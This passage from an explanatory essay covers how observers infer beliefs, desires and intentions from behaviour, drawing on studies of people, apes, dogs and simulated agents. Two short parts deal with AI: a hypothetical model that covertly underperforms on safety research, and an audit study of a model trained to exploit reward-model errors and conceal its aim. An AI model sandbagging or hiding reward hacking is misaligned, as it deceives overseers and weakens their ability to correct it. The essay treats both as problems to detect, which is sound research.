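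In the model, his desires also stay the same throughout the walk. This helps to separate them from his beliefs, because the observer can see when he learns what is in the far spot. But the separation is only partial, because a stronger desire can still make up for a weaker belief, as it did for Ada and Ben. Suppose going to look takes 2 units of effort. If he values the Mexican truck 4 units more than the Korean one, he will go only if he thinks it is more likely than not to be there. If he values it 20 units more, a probability just over 10% is enough. How much the observer favours a strong belief over a strong desire as the explanation depends on the prior.

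Sixteen people watched 73 of these walks and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the student wanted each food and what he had expected to find. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. Baker and colleagues also tried three simpler models.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desire | Correlation with judgements of belief |
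|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only which way he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The last model, which does not represent a mind, matched people's judgements of belief about as well as the full model. Its ten weights were fitted to the ratings, which gave it an advantage, and its predictions fell into two clusters while people's ratings varied more smoothly. Even so, a high correlation for beliefs alone would be weak evidence that people reason as the full model does. The evidence is stronger because the full model predicted both kinds of judgement.

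These correlations measure only how closely the model agreed with human judges, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no actual favourite food for either to identify. The model would have done just as well if people were usually mistaken about real students. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 animations because the paths did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people interpret the kind of irrational behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns.

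### Learning what agents are like

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network on many agents so that it could predict new ones, instead of writing down a model of a rational agent. One part of the network summarises what an agent did in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

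The researchers had made the agents, so they could check what the network learned about them. In one experiment, they trained it on 120 simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for objects. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each preferred one of four objects. The researchers then tested the network on 120 new agents of the same three kinds.

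The network received no labels for the three kinds of agent, but its summaries fell into a separate group for each kind. The summaries also reflected which object an agent preferred, except when the agent was blind, presumably because an agent that can't see an object can't head for it. The network also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by keeping to the wall on its right and one that kept to the wall on its left.

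The network's starting assumptions came from the agents it was trained on. Before seeing a new agent do anything, it could predict that the agent would move away from a corner or take the only object within reach. A simpler experiment shows how much these assumptions matter. Each agent had a fixed probability of moving in each of four directions or staying put. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one network on agents that nearly always repeated a single action and another on much more erratic agents.

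Suppose each network sees a new agent move left once. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it moves left again next time as (1 + α) / (1 + 5α), where α is small for populations of repetitive agents and large for erratic ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues used α values of 0.01 and 3, which give probabilities of 96% and 25%. After one move, an observer used to repetitive agents would therefore be almost certain about the new agent, while an observer used to erratic ones would have learned very little. The trained networks came close to the predictions of Bayes' rule, and each did best on the kind of agent it had been trained on.

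The network also learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. Objects sometimes changed places while an agent was looking elsewhere, and the agent would act as if they hadn't moved. At first the network could only predict what such an agent would do. To make it output the agent's beliefs, the researchers had to train it on agents' belief states as well as their behaviour. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the method to teams, using a single network to predict several types of agent from different teammates' viewpoints, though its assumptions about those types still come from training.

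### Grasping a bottle to drink or to pour

Human movements can be checked against the truth if the experimenter knows what each person is about to do. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. Infrared cameras tracked markers on their hands. Using 16 features of the movement, such as the height of the wrist, a statistical classifier identified the purpose of 92.3% of the grasps. Guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time. (The researchers held out one movement at a time for testing, so the classifier had probably seen other grasps by the same person.)

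People did much worse with videos that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle. Eighteen observers watched 100 grasps chosen as typical of their purpose, pouring or drinking. They scored an average of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that an observer rates a random pouring grasp as more likely to be for pouring than a random drinking grasp. Another 17 observers watched the full set of 256 grasps that the typical ones came from. They gave the right answer 51.9% of the time and scored 0.53, which was not reliably better than guessing.

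Cavallo and colleagues then worked out which features the first group's answers depended on. People tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was low late in the reach and "drink" when it was high. The researchers used these features to pick 100 new grasps they expected to be easy, and 17 new observers got 67.7% of them right. The hand's movement therefore carries a lot of information about what it will do next, but untrained people use only some of it and do well mainly when the movement is a clear example.

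Other experiments are consistent with this. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, a brain-imaging study, observers correctly identified 74% of drinking grasps and 73% of pouring grasps, close to what a model of the same kind had predicted for the movements they saw. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* notes that such studies usually show a close-up of an arm and an object from the side. When the scenes were more natural, adults could not tell the intentions apart.

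The difficulty arises partly because people with the same purpose move in different ways, so an observer who has learned one way of moving may misread another. *Doing It Your Way* found three distinct styles of grasping a bottle to pour, three for drinking, and two for putting it in a box. The most common pouring style accounted for only 44% of pouring grasps.

These experiments also use "intention" in a narrow sense. Drinking and pouring require different movements, so it makes sense that the hand prepares for them differently. Cavallo and colleagues mention the philosophers' example of a man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to someone's chest. He could be a surgeon or a murderer. Their method might show that he is about to cut, but if a surgeon and a murderer would cut in the same way, his hand movements cannot show why he is cutting.

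### Faces during an emotion

Many people think faces show emotions more directly than hands show intentions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions that researchers have studied for almost a century: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each is supposed to have a matching facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or wide eyes and a gasp for fear.

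The review cites a summary of 76 studies in which 4,487 people experienced something likely to cause one of these emotions. The predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In an updated analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30.

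Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), used the same figures to argue the opposite, noting that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect size in social psychology. Both interpretations are fair. A correlation of 0.30 matters for a theory of emotion, but it means that the strength of the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the strength of the feeling, so seeing one face isn't much help in judging what that person feels.

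How much an observer can learn from a scowl also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of those moments. If they also scowl in 2% of other moments, a scowl raises the probability of anger to 55%. If they scowl in 10% of other moments, perhaps because they often concentrate hard, a scowl raises it to only 20%. In both cases, the absence of a scowl lowers the probability only slightly, from 10% to 8 or 9%. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report how often the predicted face appears without the emotion, so we usually can't do this calculation with real figures.

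Facial expressions can depend as much on company as on feeling. In one field study described in the review, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and is supposed to show real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighters reported being. This makes sense if, as *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues, an emotion has a visible expression only when showing it to others has generally done more good than harm. Envy and regret, for example, seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

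Faces are more informative about groups than about individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 videos. The researchers could very accurately predict the average feelings a video produced from the average facial response to it. Individual expressions varied a lot, partly because people felt different things. This is good evidence that facial movements carry emotional meaning across these cultures, but averaging removes the differences between people that make a single viewer hard to read.

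Researchers have no independent measure that reliably tells one emotion from another, so to decide what someone feels, they usually rely on what that person reports or what the experimenter expects the situation to make them feel.

### Why people agree about photographs of faces

Most people can name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which may seem odd if faces are such weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues describe a summary of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Most chose a word from a short list. In a more recent experiment by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, people from several countries could use any word they liked.

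| Expected emotion | Chose the expected word, face from own culture | Chose the expected word, face from another culture | Offered the expected word freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 73% | 65% | 40% |
| Disgust | 77% | 62% | 25% |
| Fear | 72% | 58% | 35% |
| Happiness | 93% | 88% | 49% |
| Sadness | 79% | 68% | 37% |
| Surprise | 80% | 69% | 32% |

With six words to choose from, guessing would produce the expected answer 17% of the time, so people's choices clearly depend on the face. But a list also lets people find the expected word by ruling out the others. Happiness was often the only pleasant emotion offered, which may be one reason people gave the expected answer for smiles so often. The last column has no simple chance level, because people could have written anything.

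The photographs almost always showed posed expressions, and only four of the 87 experiments used spontaneous ones. The people pictured were generally not feeling the emotion, so an observer who "recognised" it was wrong about their state of mind. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused how people respond to the appearance of a face with how accurately they judge what someone feels. High agreement about a posed scowl shows that the viewers and the poser share an idea of what anger looks like.

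Real facial expressions are more complicated than that shared idea. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese participants could copy photographs of all the standard faces, but when they acted out emotional scenarios, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, found that even trained performers portrayed emotions with varied faces. An observer who relied on the standard faces would miss many sincere expressions, and anyone who wanted to look angry could easily scowl.

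### Short lists, similar bodies and shared cultures

In all these studies the observer considers only a few possibilities. The bottle is for drinking or pouring, the student prefers one of three trucks, and the simulated agent prefers one of four objects. If the true answer isn't among them, the observer usually has to give a wrong one. For example, if someone picks up the bottle to hand it to a friend, the observer will conclude that they intend to drink or pour.

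James Russell showed in 1993 that the list can strongly affect the answers. By changing the words on offer, he got people to agree that a frowning face showed fear and that a wide-eyed, gasping face showed surprise. In Srinivasan and Martinez's experiment, which had no list, 19% of the labels for the fear face were words for surprise. A high score on a short list therefore shows that people can use behaviour to tell the listed states apart, but not that they could identify the right one from everything a person might be thinking or feeling.

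*Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* found that people read the purpose of an action more easily when the other person moves as they do. One explanation is that we interpret an action with the brain systems we would use to perform it. Cues like these apply only to a limited range of bodies. In Cavallo and colleagues' experiment, for example, people were most likely to answer "pour" when the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table, and an agent without wrists would not provide that cue.

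Culture also affects how people read faces. People in the 87 experiments chose the expected word less often for faces from other cultures, and most of those experiments took place in large, developed countries. In the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and matched their expressions to the standard emotions, using what he knew about each situation. Researchers later showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea. Even when choosing from a list of nine words, the islanders did not pick Ekman's labels more often than they would have by chance. They also interpreted the gasping face, supposedly a sign of fear, as angry or threatening.

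### Learning from someone with different tastes

People can learn from the behaviour of someone unlike themselves if they know how that person differs from them. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 43 people as they watched two agents play slot machines that paid out food. One agent's tastes were similar to the participant's and the other's were dissimilar. The participants learned both agents' preferences beforehand, and a test confirmed that they had.

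Three machines gave the same three foods with different probabilities. Participants saw which machine an agent chose but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that they might have to eat the food it gave. They had to use the agents' choices to work out which machine was most likely to give them something they liked.

Copying would work with the similar agent but fail badly with the dissimilar one. Participants chose their own best machine equally often after watching either agent, but did slightly worse overall after watching the dissimilar one because they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less. A model that used the agent's known tastes to infer what each machine gave out explained their choices better than models based on imitation, even when the researchers let the imitation model reverse its preferences for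 the dissimilar agent.

The scans were consistent with this explanation. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, increased with how much the agent would value the expected food. This was true for both agents, including the one whose tastes were opposed to the participant's.

Unlike the food-truck ratings, these inferences had a correct answer, since the experimenters had set the machines' payouts. But the participants were inferring facts about the machines, not the agents' desires. Baker and colleagues' second experiment was similar. They told people which of three food carts an agent preferred, hid the carts, and asked where each one was. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.91, and again knowing the agent's preferences made its movements informative about the world.

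## What do experiments, self-reports and internal recordings add?

When two explanations fit everything an agent ordinarily does, an observer can change the agent's surroundings and see how it responds. A free shuttle distinguished Dora from Emil, for example, because their rewards implied different responses to it. The observer can also set up experiments, time the agent's choices, ask for its reasons, or record what happens inside it. All of these can rule out explanations, provided the observer knows how the evidence relates to the agent's mind.

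### Do chimpanzees understand seeing?

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists still disagree, partly because they have to infer from a chimpanzee's behaviour whether the chimpanzee infers mental states from the behaviour of others.

*Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) describes experiments from the 1990s in which Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy tested seven chimpanzees who begged for food from their caretakers. The chimpanzees immediately preferred to beg from someone facing them than from someone facing away. They might have understood that only one of the two people could see them, or they might have learned that people who face them hand over food. The researchers then had both caretakers face the chimpanzee, one with a blindfold over the eyes and the other with a blindfold over the mouth.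 At first the chimpanzees begged from both equally often. Within 4 to 20 trials they typically learned to choose the person who could see, but their choices across experiments matched a model in which they used postures and faces to predict what people would do.

Brian Hare and colleagues got more encouraging results when chimpanzees competed for food. In their experiments, which Heyes (2014) reviews in *Animal mindreading*, a person hid food near a low-ranking chimpanzee while a dominant one was behind a door on the other side of the enclosure. The low-ranking animal was more likely to go for the food if the dominant's door had been closed while the food was hidden. Hare's group concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of what others have seen and therefore know. Heyes objects that the animal may know only that a rival who was visible during the hiding usually gets the food. It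 may also be reacting to how its rival moves, since a dominant that knows where the food is might run straight for it.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that no experiment of this type can show that an animal attributes mental states. To attribute seeing to a rival, a chimpanzee must recognise visible signs of it, such as a face turned towards the food. A chimpanzee that has learned what rivals do when they show those signs can make the same prediction as one that uses the signs to infer a mental state. Extra controls don't help, because removing all the signs would also prevent a chimpanzee that does attribute mental states from knowing what the rival could see.

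Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that data can fit a hypothesis without being good evidence for it. Good evidence comes from a "severe test", one that could have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was. Halina argues that the experiments severely tested mindreading but not the rival explanations, and so supported only mindreading. By Bayes' rule, however, a result that two explanations predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, whichever one the test was designed for. A better reason to discount many of the rival explanations is that people made them up to fit the results, without independent evidence, so they were not very probable to begin with.

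Heyes makes a similar complaint about rules based on common sense, but also thinks researchers overlook simpler processes that psychologists have already found. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could, which seemed to show that people automatically track what others see. But the effect was just as strong when an arrow replaced the figure, so the adults may have been slowed only by seeing something that pointed to one side.

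### Learning from one's own eyes

Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998. An animal first tries two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets another animal or a person wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone else use the goggles, so it can't have learned how their wearers behave. If it treats only wearers of the see-through pair as able to see, it must be using its own experience with the goggles.

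Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried a version of this on 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They used two white cloth barriers that looked identical from a distance. Up close, one group found that they could see through their barrier, and the other found that theirs was opaque. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. After the actor goes behind the barrier, the costumed character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. When the actor comes back and reaches towards the middle, an ape that thinks the barrier is opaque should expect the actor to search the original box.

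The researchers tracked the apes' eyes during the six seconds of reaching and scored each ape by

(time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looks at the original box for three seconds and the other for one scores 0.5. The apes that had found the barrier opaque looked significantly longer at the original box. The others showed no preference, as we would expect if they thought the actor knew that both boxes were empty. The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033). However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The result supports the idea that apes use their own experience of seeing, but it needs to be replicated.

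It also leaves another explanation open. Robert Lurz and Josef Perner had pointed out that an animal could pass such tests by learning which barriers block a straight line between the eyes and an object, and how others behave when something blocks it. Kano and colleagues accept that the apes might have done this. Heyes considers this possible in principle, but wants independent evidence that animals think about barriers in this way before taking it seriously. Scientists in every field have to choose among theories that fit the same data, and they usually test further alternatives when they find reasons to.

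Povinelli disagrees, and says the ape experiment has the same flaw as the earlier ones. Lurz and colleagues had meanwhile tried to use a mirror to separate seeing from lines of sight. When a person faced away, their chimpanzees begged more if a mirror showed the person's face than if a photograph of the face hung in the mirror's place. Povinelli thinks this shows only that a face in a mirror looks more real than one in a photograph, and that chimpanzees beg more from realistic faces.

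Lucrezia Lonardo and other researchers later tested 92 pet dogs (*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, 2024). The dogs learned which of two tunnels, one blue and one yellow, contained an opaque screen and which contained a transparent one. When they heard someone chopping food out of sight, 23 of the 32 dogs in the first experiment went first to the tunnel they could see through. But they were no more likely to follow a person's gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and in a second experiment dogs did not prefer to steal a treat that the opaque screen hid from the person. Learning what a screen does is evidently not enough to pass the test, which makes the ape result more interesting. The dogs' failure doesn't prove that they can't understand seeing, since they may have had other reasons for ignoring the screens. Chimpanzees in an earlier study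 also failed a gaze-following version of the test but passed one about stealing food.

### The same work with a different purpose

A simpler kind of experiment uses matched tasks. The observer changes one feature of a task, keeps the rest the same, and compares the agent's performance. Suppose a company suspects that its language model covertly does worse work on safety research than on other research. The company could give the model the same coding tasks, described once as safety research and once as research on making AI more capable.

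The tasks need the same coding skills under either description. If the model reliably completed fewer of them under the safety description, a lack of skill could not explain the difference, so something about the description must have made the model do worse.

The comparison would not show why the model did worse on tasks labelled as safety work. The model might be holding back on work it objected to, or it might have learned in training to write different code whenever the instructions mention safety. To test whether objections matter, researchers could keep the safety label and remove the details the model objects to. If it still did worse, objections to those details could not be the whole explanation.

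### Hesitation and attention

An observer who records only the final choice can't tell whether someone was careful or hasty. Response times help, as they did in the experiment with bars and target angles. A common way to interpret them is the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In a simple version, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. If evidence for the better option builds up at an average rate v, and the person stops when the balance reaches a in either direction, then

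P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and the amount of noise is set to 1. Someone with v = 1 and a = 0.5 chooses the better option 73% of the time, and so does someone with v = 0.5 and a = 1, because av is the same. Their average times are 0.23 and 0.92 seconds. An observer who knew only their choices could not distinguish them, but one with a stopwatch could tell that the slower person has weaker evidence and waits for more of it.

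An observer can't tell from response times whether the evidence is weak because the options are almost equally good or because the person is paying little attention. The researchers who used the bars knew how large each difference was, but nobody knows this in advance for a choice between two jobs. Response times also include reading the question and pressing the button, and the observer has to estimate and subtract the time these take.

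Eye movements are also ambiguous. Kano and colleagues treated a long look at a box as a sign that an ape expected the actor to search there, but apes may also look at something because it is bright or because they last saw food there. To control for this, the researchers showed every ape the same video, so a feature of the video could not by itself cause a difference between the groups. This makes the comparison between groups easier to interpret than any single ape's gaze.

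### Asking for reasons

The easiest way to find out why the walker passes the near café is to ask. An answer such as "I thought it was still empty" would settle the question in a few seconds, which ten years of watching could not do. Dora could tell us that she likes sitting in the far café.

We can rely on self-reports only if people know their own reasons, mean what we take them to mean, and have no incentive to mislead us. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, explains why we can't get these assumptions from observation. Everything a person says is part of their policy, so the theorem about planners and rewards applies to speech too. One of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour is that they are perfectly rational and their statements are "speech acts", made for their effect, like a dishonest politician's promises.

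Adding more statements doesn't solve this. People have written thousands of psychology papers about preferences and biases, but a program without a concept of preference would learn from them only that humans write such papers. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", would teach the program enough to interpret the rest. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too hard to tell apart from a few examples. Armstrong thinks that anchoring, for instance, is formally much closer to a taste than to a racial bias.

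Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on the essay that an observer could compare what people do with what they approve of. People give less weight to the future when they act than when they say how they would like to act. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This could help explain why someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. But some smokers may say they want to quit because they think they ought to, and then the bias would be in what they say.

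Researchers face the same problem when they train language models on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that inferring what people value from such judgements requires a model of how people make them. Someone who prefers one video of a robot crossing a room may be judging the distance covered or how good the robot's final position is. An observer who assumes the wrong one will learn the wrong values. The researchers tested whether they could influence people to judge in the way the model assumes. This may make the judgements easier to interpret, but it changes people's behaviour to fit the model.

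### Looking for beliefs in the brain

Brain recordings don't show which activity corresponds to which belief, so a neuroscientist looking for an animal's beliefs in them needs some idea of what the animal believes from moment to moment. Inverse rational control is a method for inferring these beliefs from behaviour. It assumes that the animal acts optimally given its own understanding of the task, which may be mistaken, and searches for the understanding and rewards that best explain its actions.

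In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue to whether any is there. Food gives a reward of 1, pressing a button to open a box subtracts 0.3, and each step between the boxes subtracts 0.2. The animal knows how the task works but is wrong about the probabilities. At one box, food has a 15% chance of appearing in each time step if the box is empty, and a 5% chance of disappearing if it is full. The animal thinks these chances are 20% and 10%.

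Just after opening the box, the animal knows that it is empty. If we ignore the coloured light, its belief then changes by the rule

new belief = old belief × (1 − chance of disappearing) + (1 − old belief) × chance of appearing

| Time steps since the animal opened the box | Real chance of food | Chance in the animal's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
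| 10 | 67% | 65% |

For simplicity, suppose the animal considers only the immediate payoff. It will open the box when it thinks the chance of food is above 30%, which happens after two steps. An animal that knew the real chances would wait for three steps, but if it also minded pressing the button less, with a penalty of 0.25, it would open the box after two. So we can't tell from a single early press whether the animal is wrong about the food or minds pressing the button less.

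The coloured lights help because they change the animal's belief in many ways, and the same rewards and mistaken assumptions have to explain its actions each time. Wu and colleagues start with a guess about those rewards and assumptions, estimate the beliefs the animal would have had at each moment, adjust the guess to make its actions more probable, and repeat. They recovered the rewards and mistaken assumptions of a simulated animal this way. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, did the same for simulated agents that steer towards a briefly flashing target. They warn that inferring rewards and beliefs together is in general ill-posed, and solvable only when the model is sufficiently constrained. A model that fits a real animal's behaviour well could still be the wrong kind of model.

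Researchers can test the estimated beliefs against neural recordings. The method estimates a belief for every moment, including those when the animal sits still, so researchers can look for neurons whose activity rises and falls with it. They can then check on new data whether the activity follows the estimated belief more closely than it follows the lights or the animal's movements. If it does, the brain is probably keeping track of something like that belief. The recordings would not determine the exact probabilities, because the same activity would also match any other quantity that rises and falls at the same times. We would need a further assumption to infer from a recording of Cleo's brain whether she gives rain a probability of 20% or 50%.

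These papers tested the inference on simulated agents, whose beliefs the researchers knew. If researchers studying a real animal find no neurons that match the estimated beliefs, the estimates could be wrong, or the brain could represent the beliefs in a way nobody has thought to look for.

### Recording every part of a chip

Complete recordings would remove the worry that researchers had missed the right neurons. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a full wiring diagram, could record every transistor, and could disable any of them. They also knew how the chip worked, because engineers had designed it.

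The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what animals can no longer do after part of the brain is damaged. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Others stopped only one game. Someone who knew nothing about computers might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it does some small job, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter only in that game. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen, although they had no special role in producing it.

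The methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Brains differ from chips, so some of the methods may work better on brains. But Jonas and Kording had more complete data than anyone has had from an animal's brain, so missing data can't explain the failure. They lacked suitable ideas about what the parts might be doing. Inverse rational control starts with such an idea, which makes its results easier to interpret but more dependent on the idea being right.

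### Auditing a language model

Access to an agent's insides can still be very useful for answering a specific question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. Language models often learn from a reward model, a program that scores their answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and not to reveal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

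Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three of them could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed to discover the aim. The successful teams' methods included conversations with the model, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

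This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a language model is trying to do, but we can't tell how much access to the internals helped, because the same three teams also had the training data, which records how the model came to be as it is. Only one team was limited to conversation, so its failure might have been bad luck. The auditors also knew that there was an aim to find, which an observer of an ordinary agent would not know.

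### Would a perfect model of the brain be enough?

In a discussion of Armstrong's essay, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered that we would still need a rule for inferring the person's beliefs and preferences from the model. We could know what an agent will do (its policy) and how it does it (its algorithm) without knowing which parts of the algorithm to call preferences.

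A brain's algorithm might have three parts, two of which receive information and pass their results to the third, which chooses an action. We could call one of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences", or swap the labels, and a diagram of the algorithm would look the same. We could also draw the boundaries differently, so that the first two parts only pass information along and the third does everything else, as in the earlier example of the indifferent planner.

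We can rule out many of these labellings by adding assumptions. For instance, we could require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, or count shouting and a red face as signs of anger. Armstrong thinks a few such rules might be enough, but only if human preferences and beliefs are distinct enough for us to identify them this way.

Sensible labels often make behaviour easier to describe, which gives some reason for hope. When the teams in an ice hockey match change ends for the second period, a description of what each team is trying to do needs only one correction, while a description of how the players move has to change in almost every detail. If preferences simplify our descriptions of people in the same way, a machine studying a perfect brain model might find them useful too. It would still need some reason to treat these useful quantities as what the person wants, especially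 where they include habits or biases that the person would rather not have.

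## Can two agents behave identically and have different minds?

Suppose an observer knew an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Many pairs of planner and reward function would still fit that policy. Philosophers disagree about whether the observer would have anything left to learn about the agent's mind. Behaviourists hold that a mind consists of tendencies to behave in certain ways, so two agents with the same policy have the same mind. Their critics argue that the same behaviour could come from different minds, or from something with no mind.

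### Minds as patterns of behaviour

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces logical behaviourism to an idea from mathematics. Logicians had shown how to rewrite statements about numbers as statements about sets. In the 1930s, philosophers in Vienna likewise hoped to translate all statements about pains and thoughts into statements about actual and possible behaviour. Nobody ever carried out the translation. Later behaviourists claimed only that the meanings of mental words guarantee some link with behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally wince or complain.

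These philosophers did not deny that people have pains. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explains Gilbert Ryle's view with the example of brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden event that makes it break. In the same way, to say that someone is in pain is to say what they would do in various circumstances. On this view, two people who would always do the same things cannot differ in pain, just as two glasses that break equally easily cannot differ in brittleness. An essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy applies this to people who supposedly only pretend to have feelings, arguing that a pretence that never stopped anywhere would be "a way of life in its own right" rather than a pretence.

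Daniel Dennett held a milder view, based on a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably this way and in enough detail really does have beliefs. A thermostat is at best a marginal case, because we can predict its behaviour just as well by knowing what its designers built it to do.

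Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody finds a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but a statement about where it is can still be true or false. He also accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict an agent equally well, with no further fact about which set was right. If so, there may be no fact about whether Cleo shares Ben's or Ada's beliefs about rain.

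### People who never show pain

Putnam thought that behaviourists had confused pain with its symptoms. He compared pain to polio, which doctors could recognise by its symptoms before anyone knew what caused it. After researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. "Polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Putnam argued that pain is what normally causes winces and groans, and that a cause can occur without its usual effects.

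Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" whose ideology forbids any display of pain. The adults never wince, sweat or clench their fists, though they will mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. These reports, and the cries of their young children, might still give a behaviourist grounds for attributing pain to them, so Putnam removed these signs too. After millions of years, the children are born sharing their parents' beliefs, and everyone stops admitting to pain. These "super-super-spartans" claim not to know what the word "pain" means. In private, each of them still finds some pains unbearable and thinks about the disgrace that a scream would bring on the family. If this story is coherent, the fact that someone is in pain does not entail that they will behave, or even probably behave, in any particular way.

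*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that behaviourists seldom claimed that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. They typically claimed only that people in different mental states are disposed to behave in discoverably different ways. In Putnam's own story, a super-spartan who is converted to our customs winces and groans like anyone else. If we converted someone who felt nothing, they would have no pain to express. The two people behave identically in ordinary life, but their policies differ, because a policy covers what they would do after a conversion.

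We could change the story so that no argument, drug or bribe would make a super-super-spartan show pain. Their policy would then be the same as that of people who feel nothing, and we could no longer tell the two groups apart by observing them in unusual conditions. But the story would also be harder to understand, because Putnam says that super-super-spartans want to scream and stop themselves by an effort of will. It is not obvious what it means to want to do something that one would not do under any circumstances.

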